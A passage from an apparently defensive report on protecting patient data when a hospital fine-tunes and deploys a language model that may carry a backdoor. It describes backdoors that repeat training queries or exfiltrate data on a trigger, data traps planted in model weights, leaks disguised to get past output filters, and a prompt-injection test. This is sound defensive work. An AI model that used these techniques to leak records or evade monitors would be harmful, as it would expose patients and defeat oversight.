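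The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which a malicious supplier could do but someone who posts poisoned text on the web could not. For attackers who can only poison training data, Khilar cites a counterargument by Kaneko. Poisoning works only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples during ordinary training, and Kaneko argues that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger learned this way. Today's scanners may not be able to do so, but the argument suggests that inspection is more likely to detect a backdoor planted through poisoned data than one built by a malicious supplier, so a clean scan is a poor reason to trust a model from an unknown supplier.

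## Training models so that they retain less private information

Because a scan can miss a backdoor in the base model, the hospital also has reason to limit how much private information its own fine-tuning leaves in the weights. It can leave some records out, remove identifiers and duplicates from the rest, stop training the model to predict patients' messages, and limit how much any one record can change the weights. These measures protect only the fine-tuning data, not the records that the hospital's software places in the context.

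### Leaving records out

A model can't memorise a record it never trained on, even if it contains a backdoor. The hospital can keep facts about individual patients in its database for the assistant to look up, and fine-tune the model only to teach it how clinic staff reply.

Training examples are more dangerous to include when the model can't work out the answer from the rest of the example. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented job applications to give a number for each applicant. When a simple rule linked the number to details in the application, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models memorised which number went with each applicant's name. The same could happen when a clinic's reply tells a patient that her potassium was 5.9 but her message never mentioned the result. The model can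 learn to predict that figure only by memorising it, so the hospital should remove such replies before training.

Leaving records out can make the assistant less useful. It may also slightly increase the risk to the remaining patients, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, studying accidental memorisation, found that models memorised more of each example when they had fewer examples. Furukawa and Oprea tested datasets with different numbers of maths problems. After clean fine-tuning, they recovered the smallest share, 0.90%, from the largest dataset, but a larger dataset gave no protection once the data contained poisoned examples.

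### Removing identifiers and duplicates

The hospital can find phone numbers and record numbers by their format, but names follow no fixed pattern. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in Munich labelled the personal details in 26,306 German discharge summaries using pattern matching, a language model and manual checks. They then trained a model to write follow-up plans with placeholders instead of names. In extraction tests, the model produced 4,507 placeholders after this training, compared with 1,788 before, which prevented some disclosures. If the hospital trained its assistant this way, the assistant might sometimes write a placeholder where a patient expects a name.

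A message without a name can still identify someone if it describes a rare disease, an unusual job and a small town. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which attackers used the surrounding text to work out removed details with high accuracy.

Removing duplicate messages takes little effort and is worth doing, since Rashid and colleagues found that duplicates sharply increased recovery, but it doesn't make the remaining messages safe. In the Munich summaries, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorised them only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect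 that a name's surroundings and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

### Training only on the responses

The hospital can set its fine-tuning software to train the model to predict only the clinic's replies, not the patients' messages. The model still receives the messages as input, but training no longer rewards it for reproducing them. Furukawa and Oprea tested this with and without 100 poisoned examples. The table shows the percentage of training questions they recovered almost word for word.

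| Data and model | Clean data, whole example | Clean data, responses only | Poisoned data, whole example | Poisoned data, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.84 | 1.19 | 6.48 | 1.70 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 1.07 |
| Maths and coding, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Maths and coding, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.90 | 0.61 | 6.07 | 0.77 |

For the Qwen model on maths, the change cut the number of recovered questions from about 327 to 86. Some of those 86 were probably guesses, because the same model produced 0.51% of the questions before any fine-tuning. A looser measure, which compares meaning, still put recovery at up to 2.94% after poisoning.

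The base models in these tests had not been tampered with. The query-repeating attack does use a tampered base model, but *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that it also depends on the deployer training the model to predict the queries, so training only on responses should weaken that attack too. The measure should also have little downside, since the assistant needs to write replies, not patients' messages. The hospital only has to check its software's default setting.

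Private information in the replies remains exposed. In one *TRAP* experiment, models read a medical case with an invented patient identifier and trained only on the diagnosis. The models still memorised which diagnosis belonged to which identifier, and the researchers could detect this by giving them the identifier without the case. A clinic reply that names a patient and discusses her HIV test would be exposed in the same way.

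### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit how much one record can change a model is to train for less time. Developers usually set some records aside and track how well the model predicts them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising until the models had trained for roughly ten times as long as it took for those predictions to stop improving. Stopping when the predictions were best therefore prevented much of the memorisation, and a lower learning rate prevented more.

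Early stopping protects unusual records least. In another experiment, the correct answer to a small share of 2,000 training examples was a random number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorise it. The rarer these examples were, the more strongly the model memorised them. Training continued because the overall score kept improving on the ordinary examples, and the model could memorise the random numbers further with every extra pass. The records of the hospital's few patients with rare conditions could be memorised in the same way, even if the score on held-out messages is good.

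### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and P means probability. D is the hospital's dataset, and D′ is the same dataset without one of its records. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would name Mrs Hale's diagnosis when asked. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and Szep and colleagues set it to 1 in 100,000.

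Suppose a model trained without Mrs Hale's message would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming her diagnosis. The table shows the formula's upper limit on that chance if her message is included. The last column is for an attacker who is initially 5% sure that a particular message is in the data and then studies the model. Both columns ignore δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of naming the diagnosis | Most the attacker's 5% could become |
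|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 55 | 55 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.4% |

The attacker learns little at ε = 1. Under the formula, the attacker could become almost certain at ε = 8, although a real attack may achieve much less.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, enforces the limit at every step:

1. The software picks a random batch of records and calculates how each record would change the weights.
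2. It clips each change to a maximum size. If the maximum is 1 and a strange message would cause a change of size 12, the software shrinks that change to 1.
3. It adds the clipped changes together, then adds random noise in proportion to the maximum.
4. It updates the weights and repeats the process.

Clipping limits the effect of any one record, and the noise hides whether a particular record contributed. Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the final ε depends on the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

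The guarantee applies to each record separately, so it is weaker for a person or fact that appears in several records. If a patient wrote 12 of the messages and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all 12 together weakens to about ε = 12. The hospital could treat all of one patient's messages as a single record, but it would then need more noise for the same ε. Szep and colleagues also note that differential privacy hides who contributed a text but not whom the text is about. If a patient's mother, sister and doctor all mention his diagnosis in separate messages, the model can learn it from any of them.

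### Loose guarantees and tampered base models

Many developers accept a large ε because they expect real attackers to learn much less than the formula permits. The formula covers an attacker who watches every training step and a record that is the only one to change a particular weight, both of which are unusual in practice.

Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who tampers with a base model can make differentially private training leak almost as much as its guarantee allows, even without seeing the intermediate training steps. They built a unit into the model that only one chosen record would activate. When that record was in the training data, clipping limited the size of its effect, but nearly all of that effect went into the unit's weights, where no other record interfered. The attacker then queried the finished model with the record and checked whether the output had changed.

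This was a membership test on image classifiers with some of their weights frozen, and the attacker already had the record, so it doesn't show that an attacker could recover a patient's message from a language model. But if the hospital doesn't trust the base model's supplier, it shouldn't count on the actual leakage being lower than the formula's limit. Feng and Tramèr conclude that budgets above ε = 8, which developers have used in production, are unsafe in that situation. A guarantee of ε = 1 would still hold, because the formula applies to any starting model.

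*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that differential privacy greatly reduced the success of the query-repeating attack but made the model much worse at maths. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 competition maths problems. Without differential privacy, the mean match ratio was 50.9%, and the model solved 14.0% of a separate set of problems. With it, the match ratio fell to about 1% at every setting, but the model solved only 1.2% of the problems at ε = 4, 2.2% at ε = 8 and 4.6% at ε = 100. Training with differential privacy also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory.

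At ε = 100, the formula sets almost no limit on what the model can disclose, so the guarantee can't explain why the attack failed. The noise and clipping probably kept the model from learning much from the problems, which would explain both results. These results don't show that a loose guarantee is enough against a tampered model, because Feng and Tramèr's attacker targets a single known record and needs to detect only one change.

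The loss of accuracy was much smaller in some of the Munich experiments. With ε = 6, differential privacy removed about 9% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the discharge summaries and 16% on a set of about 27,600 synthetic financial documents. On 2,553 pathology reports, it removed 54%. The tasks differed, but small datasets are generally harder to protect with differential privacy because there are fewer records to average out the noise. With 5,000 messages, the hospital should expect a substantial loss of accuracy.

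### Four mitigations compared

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other measures. Regularisation, applied during fine-tuning, discourages the model from predicting labelled names. The other two are applied after fine-tuning. Unlearning trains the model to assign lower probabilities to a set of known names, and preference training teaches it to prefer text with masked names over the original text.

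To test for leaks, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it continued with any name from the dataset. The table shows the results for two Llama models on the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the real ones. The figures for the fine-tuned versions of the smaller model are averages over three to five training runs.

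| Training | 1B: task score | 1B: different names | 8B: task score | 8B: different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 719 | 0.399 | 1,002 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 1,081 | 0.739 | 310 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 273 | 0.715 | 558 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 1,161 | 0.635 | 861 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 1,007 | 0.701 | 18 |

Differential privacy did best in the smaller model and preference training in the larger one, so the hospital can't assume that the best method for one model will suit another. Regularisation backfired in the one run reported for these summaries, with 2,227 different names. Applying preference training after differential privacy didn't combine the advantages of both.

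The first row shows that the measure also counts names the models did not learn from the private records. The models without fine-tuning had never seen these records but still produced hundreds of the names, presumably because many patients have common ones. A stricter test also gave the smaller model the first letter of each name and counted only the correct name for that place in the text. By this count, the model leaked about 46 names after ordinary fine-tuning and about 27 after fine-tuning with differential privacy, a reduction of 40%.

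All of these tests measured accidental memorisation in models without a backdoor. Preference training might be the least dependable method against a model with a backdoor, because it teaches the model to withhold names in ordinary use but does not teach it to withhold them when a trigger is present.

### Comparing two halves of the data

Two newer methods split the records in half and train a separate model on each half. Whatever both models learn is probably general knowledge, such as how to answer a question about side effects, while something only one model learns is more likely to come from a particular patient.

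*TRAP* uses the model trained on one half as a reference for the other. For each token in its training data, the second model minimises:

loss = −log p + w × max(0, log p − log r − t)

Here, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and r is the probability that the reference model gives it. The threshold t is usually 0, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the next token is part of a patient's phone number, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 while the reference gives it 0.1. The penalty applies because the model's probability is much higher than the reference's. With w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the effect of ordinary training, which would make that token more likely. If both models gave the token 0.8, there would be no penalty. The penalty is computed from the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to label the sensitive text.

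Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, using student essays and medical cases as well as the job applications. In one test with 20 secrets among 2,000 examples, an ordinary model memorised the secrets almost perfectly. *TRAP* reduced memorisation nearly to the level of a model trained without the secrets, with very little loss of prediction accuracy. Differential privacy reached that level only with several times the prediction error. However, 20 secrets are too few to rank the best methods, and *TRAP* has no formal guarantee. The finished model is also trained on only half of the data, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

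Segal and colleagues keep both models and combine their predictions each time the system writes a token. Suppose the system is choosing among ten drug names, and one model has memorised a patient's message. That model gives her drug 91% and the others 1% each, while the other model gives every drug 10%. The researchers divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a single spike, then take the lower value for each drug and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The patient's drug gets 15%, compared with 53% without the division. Segal and colleagues also keep only the ten most informative differences between each model's predictions and the base model's, and use the base model's values for the rest.

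In their test, an attacker tried to recover the ten-digit identity numbers of invented people. The success rate fell from 73% for an ordinary fine-tuned model to less than 0.1%, with no visible loss of next-token accuracy on the other datasets. The method also has a proven limit on how much the combined system can reveal about a record compared with a model that never saw it. The proof requires each sensitive record to be in only one half, so the hospital would have to keep all of a patient's messages together. It would also have to run three models for every reply.

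Neither study used a tampered base model, although the published backdoor that repeats queries would make a suitable test. Comparing two models, each trained on half of the data, might well help against that backdoor, because each model would tend to repeat messages found only in its own half. The comparison would be less likely to stop Feng and Tramèr's data traps, because an attacker who obtained the model files could read the captured records even if the model's predictions revealed nothing.

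## Access control and monitoring in deployment

Unlike the fine-tuning messages, the patient records that the assistant looks up while running need to be protected by permissions, which are rules about who may read what. The hospital can enforce these with ordinary software that sits between the model and the records, or it can train or instruct the model to respect them. If the model might have a backdoor, the hospital can rely only on the software.

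### Why a permission outside the model holds

A language model only produces text, so it retrieves a record by writing a request that another program carries out or refuses. If that program refuses every request for records the logged-in user may not see, a backdoored model can't obtain them by repeating the request, because the attacker's changes to the model's weights don't affect the program's access check.

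When a model learns access permissions in training, they are stored in the same weights that an attacker may have altered. Even without a backdoor, training does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, point out that a database enforces exact rules about what each user may see, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded and has no built-in way of identifying the user. In their example, a hospital clerk gets a patient record meant for clinicians.

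Access-control software protects records only if it checks every route to them, takes the user's identity from the login rather than from text that the user or the model wrote, and has been given the correct permissions. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that controls which resources an agent can reach through programming interfaces and web pages. It enforces the permissions it receives but doesn't work out what they should be. If the hospital's records system gives every clerk a doctor's permissions by mistake, software like this will let every clerk's assistant read whatever a doctor can.

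### How well models keep to permissions

The easiest way to restrict a model is to tell it what it may do. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this method on three models with 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. In one task, a data analysis agent gets a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and demanding an urgent refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

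| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, with a list of permitted ones | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The scores were zero because a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, then checked each call in case the model named a tool it hadn't been shown. A backdoored model would also score zero, as long as nobody had tampered with the program, its register of tools or the users' credentials.

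The other columns probably make the models look worse than they would be in practice, because Uppala required them to choose a tool every time. In a separate test, the models could choose no tool, and they received 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in its instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with only 13% for Llama and 35% for Qwen, so good behaviour in one model is weak evidence that another will behave well.

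Removing the tools added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request and never blocked a permitted call, but it changed which tools the models picked for ordinary work. Compared with giving the models a list, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, so the hospital should test its assistant again after restricting its tools.

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the permission into the weights. Its models answer certain questions only when the system prompt contains a secret key, which the researchers designed as a backdoor trigger. On medical questions, the Llama 3 version answered everything it should have and, judging by its published scores, only about 0.5% of what it should have refused. Protecting facts about particular people, which is closer to the hospital's problem, proved harder. The scores imply that, without the key,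 the three models answered between 5 and 69 of 400 questions about invented authors, or 1% to 17%.

Liu and colleagues tried random wrong keys, and none worked, but guessing is the weakest way to attack such a system. The key is in the system prompt, and a model with the length-triggered backdoor described earlier could copy system prompts that were not in its training data. Anyone who obtains the key can reach everything it unlocks, because the method has one fixed key and only two levels of access.

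In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura and colleagues tested whether models could decide if a user in a given role is allowed the answer to a database question. A fine-tuned Mistral model refused 92.9% of forbidden requests in the collection it was trained on. In another collection it refused 80.7%, and about 44% of its refusals there were mistakes. Adding a second model to check each database query generally helped, but every approach became less reliable as the permission rules got longer. The researchers determined the right answers for their tests with ordinary software that compared each query with the user's permissions. A hospital with permissions precise enough for such software could use it, instead of a model, to make the decision.

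Nobody had sabotaged the models in these studies, and a backdoored model could pass every one of these tests.

### One request from login to log

Suppose Mrs Hale logs in to ask the assistant about her heart medication and have her latest results sent to a specialist. The hospital's software attaches her patient number to the session. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar arrangement, in which the system around the model works out what a user may access and adds these permissions to each query, so the user can't change them. The model shouldn't be able to change these permissions either.

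The model may write the search terms, but the software adds the patient number, so the database returns only that patient's records. Sometimes more than one person will see the result, as when a doctor asks the assistant to draft a letter to Mrs Hale. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that the search should then return only what all of those people are allowed to read. The doctor's permission isn't enough, because anything in the model's context could end up in the letter.

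The software next gives the model only the data it needs, here the medication list and the latest heart results. The rest of Mrs Hale's file stays in the database. The hospital can set fixed rules for common requests, so it doesn't have to trust the model to choose the data.

The model then sees only the tools for this task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which a separate program holds the passwords and acts on the agent's behalf, so the agent has no password to disclose. The hospital's program should also look up the specialist's address in its own directory rather than accept one the model has written.

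Another program checks the reply and the referral for other patients' details before the software sends them. The software logs the user, the records retrieved, each tool call and its destination, the reply, and the model version. The model must not be able to edit this log. The log will contain patient data, so it needs its own permissions and a deletion date.

### Records exposed by one triggered request

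Suppose the hospital has 100,000 patient files, one per patient, and each search returns up to three, the number of documents Chen and colleagues used in their tests. The table shows the most that one triggered request could expose if every search returned new files and the backdoor disclosed all of them.

| What the model can read | One search | 20 searches | No limit on searches |
|---|---|---|---|
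| All 100,000 files | 3 | 60 | 100,000 |
| One clinician's 200 patients | 3 | 60 | 200 |
| The logged-in patient's file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A chatbot that searches once per message exposes three files per message, whether it can read 200 files or 100,000. An agent that decides for itself how often to search could retrieve everything it has permission to read. Limiting searches therefore helps most when permissions are wide, and narrow permissions reduce the exposure even if that limit fails.

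Limits on which files the agent can read matter more over time. In the earlier example, a two-word trigger made the agent try to send out data about 96 times a month. If the agent can read only the logged-in patient's file, a month of activations exposes 96 files at most. If clinicians use the agent and each activation exposes 200 patients' files, the total could reach 19,200, though it would be lower if the same clinicians set off the backdoor repeatedly. If the agent can read every file, the first activation could expose all 100,000.

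An attacker who queries the assistant from a patient's account would gain almost nothing under the third arrangement, because the assistant can read only that patient's file, whereas under the first the attacker could collect strangers' files three at a time. The hospital's patient assistant does not need to read more than one patient's file. A clinician's assistant sometimes does, but for most requests the clinician could select a patient first, and the software could limit the model to that file.

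### A patient's own data sent elsewhere

Read permissions can't stop the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, because the agent looks up only the current user's details, which it is allowed to see, and then sends them to the attacker. The hospital also has to control where the agent can send data.

The basic control is a list of approved outside addresses. The network, and not just the agent's software, should block everything else. The list shouldn't include services where anyone can open an account and receive files. Even a careful list can be too broad. If it contains 300 specialists, a backdoor could still send Mrs Hale's results to the wrong one, so the software should allow her referral to go only to the specialist her doctor has approved.

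Zhou and Zhang argue that data needs a separate permission each time it crosses a boundary, so permission to read a document doesn't include permission to transmit it. An agent handling Mrs Hale's file would need separate permissions to read it, pass it to an outside company that runs the model, share it with a second agent, and send the finished referral.

Information-flow control makes these rules travel with the data. The software attaches a label to each piece of data that lists who may receive it. When it combines two pieces, the result may go only to recipients who are on both lists:

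recipients(A and B together) = recipients(A) ∩ recipients(B)

Suppose Mrs Hale's results may go to her, Dr Osei and the heart specialist, while Mr Cole's may go only to him and Dr Osei. If the model reads both files before writing a letter, only Dr Osei may receive it. The software won't send the letter to the heart specialist, even if it doesn't seem to mention Mr Cole.

A model's output should go only to people who are allowed to see everything in its context. The software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the output, and a backdoored model can't be trusted to report them, so it is safest to assume that any output could contain anything the model read. With a large context, hardly anyone would be allowed to receive the output, which is another reason to give the model little data. Staff would also have to approve exceptions, such as a reminder that contains only the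 date of an appointment.

Bhatt and colleagues discuss CaMeL, a system that plans the steps of a task from the user's request and then locks them, so that text in a retrieved document can't add new ones. It mainly defends against prompt injection. If the planning model has a backdoor, it could include a step that steals data in the original plan, and the hospital would then depend on CaMeL's rules about what each step may do with data. Bhatt and colleagues argue that hiding information in a permitted reply can get around such rules. They would therefore keep data out of the context unless every recipient may read it or the user knowingly agrees to share it.

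### Private text already in the weights

File permissions apply only when a program fetches a file. A model that repeats memorised text doesn't fetch a file, so an outsider with a patient's login could extract fine-tuning messages even if every permission check worked correctly.

Restricting access to part of the weights isn't practical either. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from the model's general abilities. The hospital can instead control who uses the model. Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on.

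If only people allowed to read all of a model's fine-tuning data may use the model, no patient could use an assistant that a hospital had fine-tuned on 5,000 messages from other patients. The hospital could reserve that model for staff with access to all the messages, and train a separate assistant for patients on leaflets and invented conversations.

The rule forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. Suppose 30 staff at the heart clinic may read 2,000 of the messages, but only 120 are open to all 400 hospital staff. One way to compare the options is to multiply documents by users, which gives 60,000 for the heart clinic's model and 48,000 for the hospital-wide one. Finding the combination with the highest product is very slow for a large organisation, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each existing access list, their method finds all the documents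 that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses an early version in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

Adapters let one model serve several groups with fewer resources than a separate model for each would need. Jayaraman and colleagues train one adapter for each set of records with the same permissions and leave the base model unchanged. After a user logs in, the system switches on only the adapters for records the user may see. For someone with access to several sets, it can merge adapters or use one trained on all of those sets. If a hospital has ten departments, each with its own set of records, there are 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1). The hospital would therefore want to train adapters only for the combinations its staff need.

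*AdapterSwap* (2024) gives some idea of how much knowledge a model loses without the adapter. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On text from a restricted collection, a Llama 2 model scored 2.4 with the adapter trained on that collection and 15.2 with only the unrestricted adapters, which had not been trained on it.

The system should also choose the adapter outside the model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) keeps an adapter for each level of access but trains a small component to recognise users' keys and select the adapter. A trained component can misclassify a key, so it would be safer to select the adapter with an ordinary login check.

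With separate adapters, a backdoor in the base model that repeats fine-tuning queries could disclose only messages used to train the adapter in use. The heart clinic's staff, for example, might extract their own clinic's messages, which they are already allowed to read. Bhatt et al. and Jayaraman et al. reject differential privacy as a substitute because it limits how much a model discloses but doesn't forbid disclosure to a particular person. Separate adapters don't prevent leaks between requests in the same batch.

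### Output filters and canaries

An output filter checks the model's replies for private information. Filters that compare replies with the retrieved documents can catch openly copied text, but RAGLeak showed that they do not catch disguised text. Simpler filters search for text in fixed formats, such as identity numbers, and would miss a diagnosis.

Bhatt and colleagues point out that filters have a more basic limitation. They usually can't tell whether a reply draws on data the user isn't allowed to see. For example, Mrs Hale may read her own prescription, even though prescriptions are private. The hospital can improve its filter by giving it the patient number from the login and having it flag any other patient's name or number. The filter should also inspect tool calls.

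A canary is a planted marker that should never appear anywhere else. The hospital could add invented patients to its database, each with a unique phone number or web link. If an invented patient appears in a reply or an outgoing message, or somebody uses the link, the hospital knows data has leaked. The secrets that Moore's team planted in prompts worked the same way.

Canaries detect large thefts much better than small ones. If c is the share of files that are canaries and an attacker takes n files at random, the chance of taking at least one canary is:

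chance = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If 200 of 100,000 files are canaries, an attacker who takes three files has about a 0.6% chance of taking at least one canary. The chance rises to about 11% for 60 files and 86% for 1,000. Taking a canary raises an alarm only if the hospital recognises its marker or the attacker uses it. Chen and colleagues reported that CanaryRAG, a canary-based defence, barely reduced the success of RAGLeak.

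If the software limits each patient's session to that patient's own file, no legitimate request should retrieve a canary, which is the record of an invented patient. If one appeared even once, that would be strong evidence that the permission check had failed. But canaries would not detect a backdoor that sends out each patient's own file.

### Rate limits and alerts

A rate limit restricts how much one account can request in a given time. Suppose an attacker with a patient's login can reach all 100,000 files and gets three new ones with each request. Collecting everything would take at least 33,334 requests, or 334 days at a limit of 100 requests a day. If the attacker instead stole the login of a clinician with 200 patients, collecting those patients' files would take only 67 requests, which the attacker could make in a day.

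A limit on the number of patients whose files are opened is more useful than a limit on requests. If a clinician normally opens 25 files a day, the hospital could require approval for more than 60. An agent that went through all 200 files would exceed that limit, but one that stole three files would not. The limit should cover the agent's searches as well as the clinician's messages, because one message can trigger many searches.

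An attempt to reach a blocked address should trigger an immediate alert, even though the software has already prevented the leak, because an assistant with a short list of approved recipients has little reason to try any others. Zhou and Zhang also describe a system that keeps a session's history and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. The hospital could use this to stop an agent from reading stored patient data and then searching the public web in the same session, even though the hospital might allow either action alone.

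Alerts are useful only if someone has time to investigate them. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 replies a month would produce about 100 false alarms, or about three a day. A small team could investigate that many, but not the false alarms from several filters that each wrongly flagged 10%.

### After a suspected leak

The hospital should first block all outgoing connections from the assistant and turn off its tools. Staff or a simpler service can keep answering patients. The hospital should save copies of the model, adapters, code, settings and logs before anyone repairs or deletes them, because replacing the model immediately could destroy evidence of a backdoor.

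The hospital then has to cancel the assistant's access everywhere. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent can continue its work after the first has changed its plan, a stored copy can remain after someone loses access to the original, and a retry can repeat an action that already succeeded. The hospital therefore has to stop helper agents, clear temporary copies of records and cancel referrals waiting to go out. It should also change any password or key that was in the model's context.

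Staff can use the logs to work out whose data leaked by separating the files the model could have read from those it retrieved and those it sent out. If the logs record every search the model ran and every destination it sent data to, a hospital may be able to show that 96 of 100,000 patients were affected. Without those details, it might have to treat all 100,000 as possibly exposed.

To find the cause, the hospital can rerun the suspicious requests on an isolated copy of the system that contains only fictional patient records. Running the same requests on an unrelated model would help the hospital distinguish a backdoor from prompt injection. It should repeat each test many times because some backdoors activate in only a fraction of attempts.

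If the model disclosed records from its context, the hospital can replace the model and narrow the permissions before reconnecting the database. If it disclosed memorised messages, the hospital has to withdraw every copy of the model, including adapters and backups. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights can still query them.

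## Checking suppliers and assigning responsibility

A hospital that withdraws a backdoored model will want to know who planted the backdoor and whether the supplier's other models have it too. The hospital may need the supplier's records to find out, and it is more likely to get them if it asks for them before buying the model.

### What a supplier's records prove

Provenance records describe where a model came from. A full set would list the data sources, the training steps and settings, the people who approved each change, and the base model if the provider didn't train the model from scratch.

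Whoever planted a backdoor may also try to edit the records, so the provider has to protect them. The provider can run any file, such as a dataset or model weights, through a hash function, which turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing a single word in the file produces a different string. The provider then signs the string with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

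Suppose a provider signs its model's weights, and someone later replaces the copy on a download site with an altered one. A hospital that downloads the altered copy can hash it, see that the hash doesn't match the signed one, and reject the file. But if poisoned web text in the training data gave the model a backdoor before the provider signed it, the hashes will match. They will also match if an insider or a thief used the provider's key to sign an altered file.

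| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sources | Whether the provider used a site that later turned out to contain poison | Whether the text from each site was clean |
| Signed hash of a dataset | The data hasn't changed since signing | Whether the poison was already there |
| Training log | The steps the provider says it took | Whether the log is complete |
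| Change history | Who made and approved each change | Whether the approver missed something |
| Signature on weights and code | The files haven't changed since the key's holder signed them | Whether the signed model was clean |

A list of training data sources becomes useful once somebody finds poisoned data in a particular repository, because the provider can then look up which models it trained on that repository and warn their users. The list would rarely reveal the poisoned data in advance. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and an entry such as "public code repositories" would look the same with or without them.

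With a closed model, the hospital has no file to check. It sees only the model's name, and the provider could change the weights without changing the name. The hospital can ask for a fixed version and for notice before any change, but it has to take the provider's word that nothing has changed.

When four Canadian privacy regulators investigated ChatGPT, OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). The regulators relied mainly on written answers, staff interviews and their own tests of the chatbot. A hospital will usually have less leverage than a regulator, so it should get the provider's important statements written into the contract.

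### Safeguards inside the provider

A provider can make it harder for an insider to plant a backdoor by separating duties, so that no single employee can choose the training data, start a training run and approve the finished model. A second engineer should also review every change to the data or training code. Many poisoned examples look ordinary, so the reviewer may not recognise one, but could notice 500 new examples that nobody can account for.

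The provider also has to stop people from changing the data after the review. It can limit write access to the data store to a few employees, log every change, and set the training software to reject any dataset whose hash isn't on an approved list. These measures should stop a lone insider or someone with one stolen password, but they wouldn't stop two employees working together or poisoned data that was already on a web page when the provider collected it.

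Keeping the original data helps a provider trace poisoned data, but it also creates a store of personal information that someone could steal. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it needed its raw web data to reproduce training runs, audit them and improve its filters. It had no schedule for deleting that data, and the regulators found that its retention practices broke the law. OpenAI now says it keeps the raw data from retired datasets in a locked archive that only a small group of employees can open. The federal regulator accepted this arrangement on conditions that include regular reviews of whether OpenAI still needs each dataset. Quebec's regulator found that the arrangement still broke provincial law.

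### Regulators' findings about training data

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning* cites three regulatory cases as evidence that sensitive details remain in training data even after companies try to remove them. The cases support the general point, though two of the findings are weaker than the paper suggests.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on some of its users' conversations. It separated the conversations from users' accounts, ran them through a filter that removed certain identifiers, and told its reviewers to exclude anything that might contain personal information. The regulators concluded that some sensitive information would have remained, because the filter didn't remove opinions or personal characteristics, which can reveal a person's health or sexual orientation. They inferred this from how the safeguards worked and did not inspect the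 conversations.

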